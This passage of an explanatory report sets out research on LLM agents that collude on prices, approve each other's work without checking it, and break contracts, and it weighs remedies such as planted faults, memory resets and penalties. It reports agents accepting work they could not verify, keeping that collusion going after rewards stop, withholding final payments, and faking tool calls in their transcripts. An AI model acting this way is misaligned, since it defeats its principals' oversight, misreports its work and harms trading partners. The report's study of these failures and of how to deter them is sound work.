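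Prompt warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and the least predictable. Garra's warning more than halved the price index for agents using Fish and colleagues' first prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. In the Cournot market, a written ban on collusion did not reliably improve results. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, however, the price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely above cost. At that price, each seller would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would keep the instruction.

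Expected damages worked better in Garra's test, where three of seven runs were above the competitive price. The simulated regulator kept a running total of each seller's overcharges and multiplied it by a chance of detection that rose with the market price. It then deducted the result from the seller's profit. The agents never saw the formula, only that high prices earned them less. The deductions averaged under 5% of gross profit late in the runs. A marketplace operator would have to know the competitive price to use this method, and could wrongly penalize sellers whose costs had risen.

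Adding a third seller had the largest effect. It chose random prices around 1.47, and the two LLM agents ended at 1.33 on average, below the new competitive price of 1.38. Extra competition lowers prices even when nobody is colluding, so this result doesn't show how much collusion the new seller prevented. The equivalent for a buyer is to invite another supplier to bid. Garra ran only seven trials per prompt for each remedy, all with one model, so the ranking is tentative.

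Limits on data are less certain to work than the 7% figure suggests. With GPT-5-mini, hiding the rival's prices from one seller lowered the markup only from 57% to 42%. Limits on messages are easy to evade. After Agrawal and colleagues' overseer limited sellers' messages to five characters, some sent a downward arrow or a tilde, apparently to propose lowering prices or keeping them the same. A marketplace has little reason to give competing sellers a private channel.

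Whether mixing algorithms prevents collusion depends on the combination. Q-learning software didn't respond to the LLM agent's attempts to keep prices steady, so the two never settled on a high price. However, pairing DeepSeek models of 32 and 14 billion parameters left the markup at 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. A regulator might encourage variety across a whole market, but a single buyer can rarely choose its suppliers' software.

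The enforced rules dealt with a different kind of collusion, in which two firms divide up the products. In the 2024 experiment on which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their market, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. If the firms compete, both make both products, and each product sells for 63.3. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its best price is 70, and its profit rises from 1,444 to 1,800 per round.

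In the enforced version, a program outside the agents monitored public prices and quantities for signs of such a division. It issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions, and reinstated firms that resumed competing. Across 90 runs with six pairings of models, the average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means moderate. The rules therefore removed most of the severe cases, but much collusion remained.

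As with random audits, the chance of a penalty times its size must at least equal the gain from colluding. If colluding raises a supplier's weekly profit from 20 to 50 and the operator catches it in one week out of ten, the penalty must be at least 300. The operator also needs the power to collect the penalty, which a marketplace can get through its terms of membership but a single customer usually can't.

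### What competition law requires

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Neither rule generally forbids a firm from charging a high price just because it expects its rivals to do the same. Legal scholars still disagree about how to treat agents that arrive at high prices without any human intending it, but a bidding ring is a much clearer case because the bidders agree to collude.

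The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as being under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company can't claim a serious compliance program if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and that "The model did it" is "not compliance." Keppo and colleagues describe the department's settlement with RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software, which targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms.

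A deployer should therefore keep rivals' confidential data out of its pricing agent, block private messages to competitors' agents about prices or bids, and record prompts, model versions and decisions. It should also test the agent against copies of itself and other models before deployment. Asking the model whether it will collude is no substitute for this testing. Fish and colleagues put that question to GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and it answered that it would not collude.

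## Preventing collusion among agents that check each other's work

Besides keeping prices high, agents can collude by approving one another's work without checking it. Two agents assigned to check each other's delivery records both save effort this way, and neither has a reason to complain. Agents can learn to do this without planning it when they are paid for correct verdicts.

### Why pay for correct verdicts rewards guessing

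Suppose a checking agent earns 10 whenever its verdict is right, and the work it checks is correct with probability p. Without reading the work, it can expect 10p from approving and 10(1 − p) from rejecting. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that got 87% of its tasks right. At that rate, blind approval earns 8.7 on average and blind rejection earns 1.3. A perfect check earns 10, so reading the work is worthwhile only if it costs the checker less than 1.3. The gain from reading shrinks as the workers become more accurate.

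An extra fine for approving faulty work has to be large to change this. Luo and colleagues calculate it for a checker that gains 1 for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Blind approval still beats blind rejection unless the fine exceeds

(4p − 2)/(1 − p)

which is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 196 when p is 0.99.

### A log too long to send

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested agents under this kind of pay in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. As Luo and colleagues describe the experiment, two agents work through ten episodes together. In each episode, both agents do their own task, such as looking for a bug in some code, and then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. The logs are typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only five messages of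 200 characters, so the complete log never arrives and the rule always requires rejection.

But the feedback depends on whether the work was correct, so an agent that follows the rule learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs had at least one episode in which both agents accepted. On ten of the task sequences, the share of episodes in which both accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the tasks themselves, reached 82%.

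The agents' private notes show how the change happens. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note, compared with 11.4% of the time after any other note.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what ends collusion once it has formed. The experiment used only code-checking tasks and allowed each agent two messages of 200 characters. Each pair played for rewards until both agents had accepted in two episodes, and Cahyono then saved the pair's full history, collecting 15 histories from each of three models. Cahyono resumed each of these 45 histories many times, usually for five more episodes, and changed one thing each time. The 1,325 runs also include comparison pairs, among them 45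 that never received a reward and never colluded.

The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
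| Same fine, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, fresh agents replace both | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, agents lose past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, agents lose private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
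| Reward stops, agents lose their reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents lose all memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemini, even when the agents knew about it. GPT-6-Luna's drop to 56% was not consistent across histories. The effect may depend on the task, since in a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on database searches, the notice that the reward had stopped cut mutual acceptance to one episode in 25.

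The unexplained fine had no significant effect on any model, but it may have been too small, and a larger one might work. Each agent also earns 10 when its partner reaches the right verdict on its work. If 87% of the work is correct, two agents that always accept expect 17.4 each per episode, and two that always reject expect 2.6. A fine of 10 reduces the 17.4 to 7.4, which is still more than 2.6. A single agent would gain by rejecting for one episode, but the pair does better by colluding unless the fine exceeds 14.8. Adding the audit message reduced collusion in all 15 of GPT-6-Luna's histories but in only six of DeepSeek's and three of Gemini's.

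### Replacement, memory and a repaired channel

The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because the table counts an episode only if both agents accept. After the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

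When a colluder was paired with a fresh agent and the reward continued, collusion came back. Within five episodes, the pair had accepted together two more times in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, whether one or both agents were fresh. Collusion also came back in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model from the colluder, compared with 38 of 90 for fresh pairs with the same mix of models. The newcomers seem to have learned mainly from the reward, since only Gemini newcomers accepted clearly more often when paired with a colluder than with another fresh agent.

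Erasing all of the agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but erasing part of it had unpredictable effects. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past messages, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part it lost. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only the last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

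Finally, Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs would fit, and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Former colluders accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory never accepted it. This shows that the former colluders could still use a log to catch a fault, but not that they would always wait for one. In Luo and colleagues' version with room for the logs, the untrained model accepted work without the complete log in 35% of its verdicts, even when logs that differed only in formatting were counted as complete.

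### Collusion or practical judgment

An agent that relaxes an impossible rule may just be using common sense. Cahyono calls the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation, and further tests on GPT-6-Luna suggest no broader collusion. When an auditor asked colluding agents whether the log had arrived, they answered honestly all 60 times, even though an honest "no" lost their partner 10 points. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favor, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

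But the agents could have followed the rule by rejecting, even though they couldn't accept without breaking it. The prompt told them to reject if the evidence fell short, and to maximize reward while complying with the policy.

They were also poor at finding faults. Luo and colleagues' figures for the untrained model imply that, when the log couldn't fit, it accepted about 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work and 124 of 174 correct ones, so it was no more likely to accept good work than bad. This is unsurprising, because a summary repeats the worker's conclusion, including any mistake in it. The rates are rough because they come from one model and only 26 faulty pieces.

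The agents' persistence is also hard to defend as judgment. After learning that rewards had stopped, one Gemini agent recalled that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", and then accepted. Without rewards, the agents no longer gain together, so "habit" describes their behavior better than "collusion". Cahyono argues that they weren't merely repeating themselves, because agents with a record of rejections switched to accepting as soon as a new rule allowed summaries. But agents that respond to a new rule could still copy their own past acceptances while the rule stays the same.

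For the principal, the motive matters less than the fact that these approvals carried almost no information about quality.

### Making the rule possible to follow

A deployer should first confirm that the required evidence can reach the checker. In the drinks example, the supplier's agent can attach the full delivery record as a file instead of summarizing it in a message. Ordinary code should then block any approval until the file arrives. If the evidence is missing for a good reason, the checker needs an option besides approving or rejecting, such as passing the case to a person.

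The record should come directly from the scanner or tool that produced it. Luo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, the agents had faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

Code should do any check that it can do completely. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program caught all 553 faults that researchers had planted in research records, while two LLM judges given the same evidence caught 342 and 319.

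The pay should depend on the evidence too. Luo and colleagues score a verdict as follows:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting always scores higher than accepting when the log is missing, however reliable the workers are, and a correct rejection scores the same as a correct acceptance when the log is available. Luo and colleagues used these scores, plus a separate reward for doing its own tasks correctly, to train Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games. In ten-episode games, mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, with no detectable change in task success. The trained model still accepted 92% of the time once a log arrived. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

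The training covered one rule in one game, and it requires access to the model's weights. A deployer without that access can base payments on the same scores, but none of these studies tested whether payments alone would work.

### How many faults to plant

Even when the log arrives, a checker may not read it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) calls this the verifier's dilemma: if checking deters all cheating, a self-interested checker has nothing to find and stops checking, which makes cheating safe again. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, point out that a higher fee for checking doesn't help, because the checker can collect it without looking. A bounty for errors works only if the checker expects some errors, so their system occasionally forces workers to submit wrong answers.

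Suppose the retailer pays its checking agent 5 per delivery record, and reading a record costs the agent 2. The retailer plants a fault in a share s of the records. The agent earns a bonus of 20 for rejecting a planted fault and pays a fine of 30 for approving one. A careful reading catches 80% of the faults. Reading instead of approving blindly then gains the agent 0.8 × (20 + 30) = 40 for each planted fault, so it pays when

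40s > 2, or s > 5%

In general, the rate must exceed the cost of reading divided by (the chance of catching a fault) × (bonus + fine).

The bonus creates a new temptation to reject everything. To prevent this, the retailer also mixes in records that it knows to be correct and fines the agent 30 for rejecting one. With planted faults in 10% of records and known correct records making up another 15%, the agent's expected payoffs per record are:

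| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Reads the record | 5 − 2 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30) = 4 |
| Approves without reading | 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 2 |
| Rejects without reading | 5 + 0.1 × 20 − 0.15 × 30 = 2.5 |

If approving everything also earned the agent a favor worth 3 per record from the supplier's agent, blind approval would be worth 5, more than reading the records. The retailer would then have to plant faults in more than 12.5% of records, or raise the bonus or fine.

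Honest misses also raise the minimum. Without favors, it would rise from 5% to 6.7% if a careful agent caught only 60% of faults, about the rate of the LLM judges above. The retailer should measure how often a careful agent catches faults before setting fines, so that it doesn't treat a weak checker as a dishonest one. If the agent has no reason to value the money, the retailer can still use the results to decide which checker to keep.

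Planted faults must look like real ones and appear unpredictably. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) warns that if only certain known parties plant mistakes, checkers may examine only those parties' work. The retailer can avoid this by altering a copy of a record after the supplier submits it. The supplier's agent won't know about the change, so it can't reveal it to the checker. The retailer's software must remove the false record before it affects a payment.

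### Choosing the checkers

Choosing checkers at random makes it harder for agents to trade favors. If ten agents check one another's work and software picks one of the other nine each time, an agent that does another a favor has a one-in-nine chance of having that agent check its next piece of work. But if agents earn more by approving work without checking it, random selection doesn't remove that incentive. It applies with any partner, and Cahyono's colluding agents kept accepting work from strangers.

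The best evidence for independent checkers comes from a study of human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a different system at a random half of 473 plants. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked 20% of their readings without warning. In the second year, it also tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. The trial tested these changes together, so random assignment may not have caused most of the improvement.

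Checkers that run on the same model may agree without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base, make more of the same mistakes. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to, and models from the same family matched substantially more often. The test used harmless multiple-choice questions, so it shows that such models can converge without communicating, but not that they would approve each other's faulty work.

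Using a second model as a reviewer can help catch errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 Claude-written documents and programs. One review by a fresh copy of Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Adding more reviewers also doesn't replace testing. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some assigned to object, unanimously agreed that a nonexistent software flaw was real, but a single practical test disproved it.

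Private channels between agents are a smaller risk than some accounts suggest. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel without suggesting that they collude. The tasks included dividing up software tickets and scheduling hospital patients. Across 19 models, the channel raised a judge's rating of collusive talk by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the pair's advantage over its teammates did not detectably increase. Cahyono nevertheless cites the study as showing that such coalitions gain at the team's expense. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did gain an advantage in a larger follow-up, but the researchers had picked it because its first result was high. Even so, a checker rarely needs a private channel to the agent it checks, and monitoring the channel reduced collusion in further tests.

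### What memory should survive a reset

A reset should cover every agent in the group, because one that keeps its memory can restart the collusion. The agents can keep facts that other systems can confirm, such as contract terms, prices and delivery histories, but the reset should erase past verdicts, the reasons for them, messages between checkers and notes on what earned a reward. Cahyono's results differ too much between models for a deployer to guess which of these erased records would be safe to keep.

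Ordinary work history can also affect a checker. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that some models judge work less strictly when their context includes earlier audits and repairs. Starting each check with an empty context avoids both problems, but the checker loses whatever it had learned about a supplier. The deployer should store the old memory where the agents can't read it, since investigators may need it.

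The deployer has to fix the pay and the evidence channel before the reset. Otherwise the new agents will learn to collude too, as fresh DeepSeek pairs did within five episodes in all 15 runs. Because collusion takes a few episodes to form, a clean result right after a reset is weak evidence that the agents won't collude later, so the deployer has to keep planting faults for as long as they work together.

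## Handling cases that the contract cannot cover

The payment and penalty rules so far depend on facts that a contract can name and someone can verify, but some decisions depend on facts that no one records. The contract must then either leave those decisions uncovered or apply one rule to cases that need different treatment. Economists call such a contract incomplete.

### A delayed order

Suppose the drinks supplier's agent can expedite a delayed order by paying for a faster truck. In half of all delays the shop is about to run out, so expediting is worth 10 to the two firms together and waiting is worth 2. In the other half the shop can cope, so expediting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 8. The supplier's agent learns which case it faces by talking to the shop manager, but no record would prove it to a court or to a program that enforces the contract.

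A rule that always expedites averages (10 + 0)/2 = 5, and a rule that always waits averages (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Choosing correctly each time averages (10 + 8)/2 = 9.

Suppose the contract leaves the choice to the supplier's agent, and the supplier earns 1 on each expedited order by marking up the freight. The totals above already include this markup. An agent that considers only the supplier's profit will always expedite, so the average stays at 5.

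Suppose the agent maximizes u + λW, where u is its principal's profit, W is the total for both firms and λ is a small weight. The agent still expedites if the shop is about to run out. If the shop can cope, expediting gives the agent 1 and waiting gives it 8λ, so it waits once λ exceeds 1/8. That raises the average to 9. A contract that shares joint profit, as the coordinating supply contracts do, would have the same effect, but only if both firms can verify the profit.

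A charge also works here. If the supplier pays the retailer 1 for each expedited order, its agent gains nothing either way and can follow an instruction to do what is best for both firms. The charge requires only a record of which truck came. However, the private gain has to be known and constant. If it is 0.5 on some routes and 1.5 on others, and the contract can't set a different charge for each, a charge of 1 makes the agent always wait on the first routes and always expedite on the others, so the average returns to 5. Even then, the charge reduces the weight the agent must put on total welfare from about 0.19 to 0.06.

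### A theorem close to its assumption

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that no realistic mechanism can eliminate the loss from incomplete contracts. In their model, the world can be in finitely many states, and the contract sorts these into cells. It can respond to the cell but not to differences between states within it. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states, as with the two kinds of delay. The cooperation gap of a mechanism M is

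Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)]

where W*(ω) is the highest possible total payoff in state ω, and W(M, ω) is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under M. The theorem says that the gap is positive for every mechanism, given an assumption called strict incontractibility.

The theorem assumes that, under every mechanism, there are some states in which no best combination of actions is an equilibrium. In those states the agents get less than the maximum, and in the others they can't exceed it, so their average falls short of the maximum. Conversely, if every state has a best combination that is an equilibrium, the gap is zero. The assumption is therefore equivalent to the conclusion, and the theorem adds almost nothing.

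An incontractible cell does not always have a gap, either. No single action is best for both kinds of delay, but with a charge of 1, expediting and waiting are both equilibria in each kind, so the gap is zero.

Huang and colleagues' more informative results are proofs that the assumption holds under either of two conditions, in games where agents always gain by acting selfishly. The first is that the records look the same whether or not an agent cheats, so payments cannot depend on whether it cheated. The second is that the largest available penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating. Both conditions are common between firms. For example, a freight invoice may not show which truck the supplier used, and a small customer may have no way to collect a fine.

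They also derive a minimum loss for all mechanisms, equal to the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any wrong combination of actions. This does follow from the assumption, because both numbers are positive when there are finitely many states and actions. For the delays, the minimum is ½ × 8 = 4, the difference between 9 and 5. With 1,000 equally likely states and the same smallest loss of 8, it would be only 0.008.

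The proof also requires every mechanism to have an equilibrium in which agents don't randomize, which some games lack. If randomized equilibria count, one mechanism might lead to the best actions 99% of the time, another 99.9%, and so on. Every mechanism could then lose something, but some could lose arbitrarily little.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a broader objection to incomplete-contract theory in 1999. They argued that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may be able to write a contract about payoffs without describing the state of the world. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed these conditions because people have limited foresight and contracts are complex.

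### Hidden effort and a shared pond

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, pairs of agents played prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent always does better by acting selfishly, and stag hunts, in which an agent does better by cooperating if the other cooperates too. Each agent also chose high or low effort, which could not be observed for use in a contract. The experiment therefore tests unverifiable actions. Cooperating with high effort was always best for the pair, so it does not test choices like expediting or waiting, where the best option depends on a hidden state of the world.

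The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the best total outcome, averaged over five models. The prompt told agents to maximize their own payoff, told them to maximize the group's payoff, or did neither.

| Game and contract | Own payoff | Neither | Group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced contract in ordinary language | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
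| Prisoner's dilemma, contract enforced by code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced contract in ordinary language | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, contract enforced by code | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas but often put in little effort. When the game had no hidden effort, the prosocial prompt added only 16 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

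The last column mostly tests whether models follow instructions, because the prompt named the quantity the experiment measured. The middle column is more relevant to deployers. Without either instruction, a contract raised success in the prisoner's dilemma from 9% to almost 90%, whether or not anyone enforced it. Deployers may therefore get much of the benefit by not telling models to be selfish.

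In the other experiment, agents fished from a shared pond over many months. Moving from the least to the most prosocial setting raised the total catch by 119.6 and kept the pond alive about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 31 to the catch. Enforced contracts reduced it by 27.7 when the fish stock grew at a known rate, even though the agents could have written an ideal contract. They set the catch limits too low and renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient. This loss came from poor drafting, which better models or a standard formula could fix.

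Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from play without contracts or instructions. It was close to zero for four of the five models and at least 4.1 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure may partly reflect erratic play, since *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model sometimes identified the best selfish action and then randomized anyway to stay unpredictable.

### Whether agents keep their contracts

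An unenforced contract is useful only if agents keep it even when they would gain by breaking it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a catering contract that alternated weekly payments and deliveries over 11 weeks. Each LLM agent was prompted to maximize its own payoff and faced a program that kept the contract until the agent broke it.

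As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. This gave them a payoff about 6% higher than that of a program that kept the contract. Among suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The rates stayed high even when the contract was easy to fulfill. A preliminary analysis classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

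Some supplier breaches may have been sensible responses to a bad contract. One Claude supplier stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. The rules allowed no renegotiation or further messages, so it could not ask for a higher price. This justification does not apply to the withheld final payments.

Adding a line to the prompt that banned breaking the contract first, or one that told agents they would deal with each other again, cut first breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, customers earned about as much as the contract-keeping program, but suppliers earned substantially less. A firm that profits from breach has little reason to add such a line, and its trading partner can't see the prompt.

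Agents also break simpler promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in six one-shot games, and the models broke them in 56.6% of cases. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a breach without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the opportunities to benefit at the group's expense. They hadn't chosen these promises, so the rates may overstate how often they would break their own. Most models' stated reasoning seldom acknowledged the broken promise, so a deployer should look for breaches in payment and delivery records.

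### Contracts that agents write themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents write their own terms. Two agents paid chips to cross a board of colored squares, and each needed some of the other's chips. They could make non-binding promises to pay for each other's later moves. Across six models, agents failed to pay 32% of the time, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

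Agents could also negotiate a binding contract before moving. In one version, code carried out the agreed payments. In another, a judge model read the negotiation and decided which moves the contract covered. On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the contract interpreted by the judge model.

Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two agents needed four between them. To fill the gap, the agents proposed an average of 3.0 further deals under the coded contract and 1.4 under the judged contract. When they refused a deal under the judged contract, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, as if it already covered everything. A deployer can reduce the risk of agents treating an incomplete contract as complete by having code list what the contract leaves uncovered.

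Adding clauses to a contract may not be enough to handle contingencies. In a study by Sajja and colleagues, agents negotiated catering contracts, none of which covered contingencies such as a short delivery. When the prompt asked for such clauses, the agents added them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfill.

### Comparing the remedies

A person may be able to find out what the contract can't, such as whether the shop was running out. Suppose each check costs 3. The average values in the delay example are then:

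| How the firms handle delayed orders | Average value per order | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 5 | Nothing further |
| A person decides every case | 6 | Time to wait for an answer |
| A person reviews 10% of expedited orders afterwards | 8.85 | A fine above 10 for wrongly expediting |
| Charge of 1 per expedited order | 9 | A private gain of exactly 1, and an agent that chooses well when it gains nothing |
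| Agent with λ above 1/8 | 9 | An instruction that the agent really follows |

The threat of a fine deters false claims of urgency, so the person who reviews orders later needs to check only about one in 20. Urgent cases with much higher stakes should still go to a person before the agent acts. Neither firm should have to pay a fee to request a review. In the simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), victims of cheating had to pay to file a complaint, and few did.

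A deposit held by a third party ensures that the firms can collect the fine. The firms still need the review to determine whether an order was urgent. Deposits are better suited to clear breaches, such as a withheld final payment. If that payment is 30 and the victim can prove the breach 80% of the time, the deposit must exceed 37.5 to deter the breach.

Penalties can also discourage trade. Ng and Shen let 18 agents sign contracts with a breach penalty of 6, twice the value of one unit of goods, while adding a growing number of programmed cheats to the market. Agents broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due, and there were 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts. Honest agents earned slightly less than with no mechanism. The market did best with a free mediator, which exchanged the goods for both sides if both agreed to use it. Each condition ran only once, so small differences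 in earnings mean little.

Renegotiation suits cases that both agents recognize. If both know that the shop can cope, they both gain if the retailer pays the supplier any amount between 1 and 9 to wait. But the supplier's agent may threaten to expedite just to get paid for waiting, or claim that a calm case is urgent. The pond experiment also suggests that agents may not reopen a bad contract unless something prompts them to. A deployer could schedule reviews or have code trigger one when costs or stock leave an agreed range.

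Reputation can use facts that a firm learns but can't prove. If the retailer later hears that the shop never needed the order, it can stop trusting the supplier with the choice. If that trust is worth 2 per order to the supplier, one dishonest gain of 1 isn't worth losing it. LLM agents have responded better to lasting partners than to public records. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation six models achieved in four games:

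| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with the partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% |
| Changing partners, with only the partner's record | 32% |
| Same partner for repeated rounds | 59% |
| Mediator that acts for agents who delegate | 70% |
| Enforced contracts with payments | 80% |

Every action was observable under these contracts, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to cases the contract can't cover. With changing partners, agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which defeats the purpose of a reputation system.

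Attackers can also damage reputations without inventing trades. In the most effective attack in Ng and Shen's market, attackers cited real trades and added claims about the trader's motives that nobody could check. This cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%. A reputation system for agents should therefore record verified outcomes and leave out other agents' comments.

### When a cooperative agent meets a selfish one

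A prosocial instruction is easiest to justify where one company owns both agents, since total profit is then its own profit. Between firms, it requires an agent to give up some of its principal's money. A small λ limits each concession. With λ = 1/8, the agent gives up 1 only if total profit rises by at least 8. But a selfish counterpart can falsely claim that total profit will rise by 80, so the agent should count only benefits it can verify. Code should also cap the agent's total concessions, especially since some coding agents have kept costly deals that their principals never approved.

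Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make the shared pond collapse. In *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56% of the full cooperative payoff under contracts, while the two Gemini versions earned more than 100%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to agents that defect. They also simulated users switching to whichever model earned more. Without a mechanism, this switching drove out the more cooperative GPT-4o. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, switching raised cooperation to at least 99% of the possible gain. Enforcement and cooperative agents can support each other, because agents lose less by cooperating when there is enforcement.

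An agent dealing with another firm is safest if, by default, it keeps the contract until the other side breaks it. Most of Sajja and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating once their counterpart did, though some were slow. Claude suppliers lost an average of 19.6 to customers that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol suppliers lost nothing. Even the program that followed this rule perfectly lost about $56 of its $200 budget as a customer, because it had to pay up front and a dishonest supplier then failed to deliver. Smaller first payments or a deposit from the supplier would limit that loss. The agent should also check for an innocent explanation before it retaliates, since spoiled ingredients and lost shipments can look like a breach.
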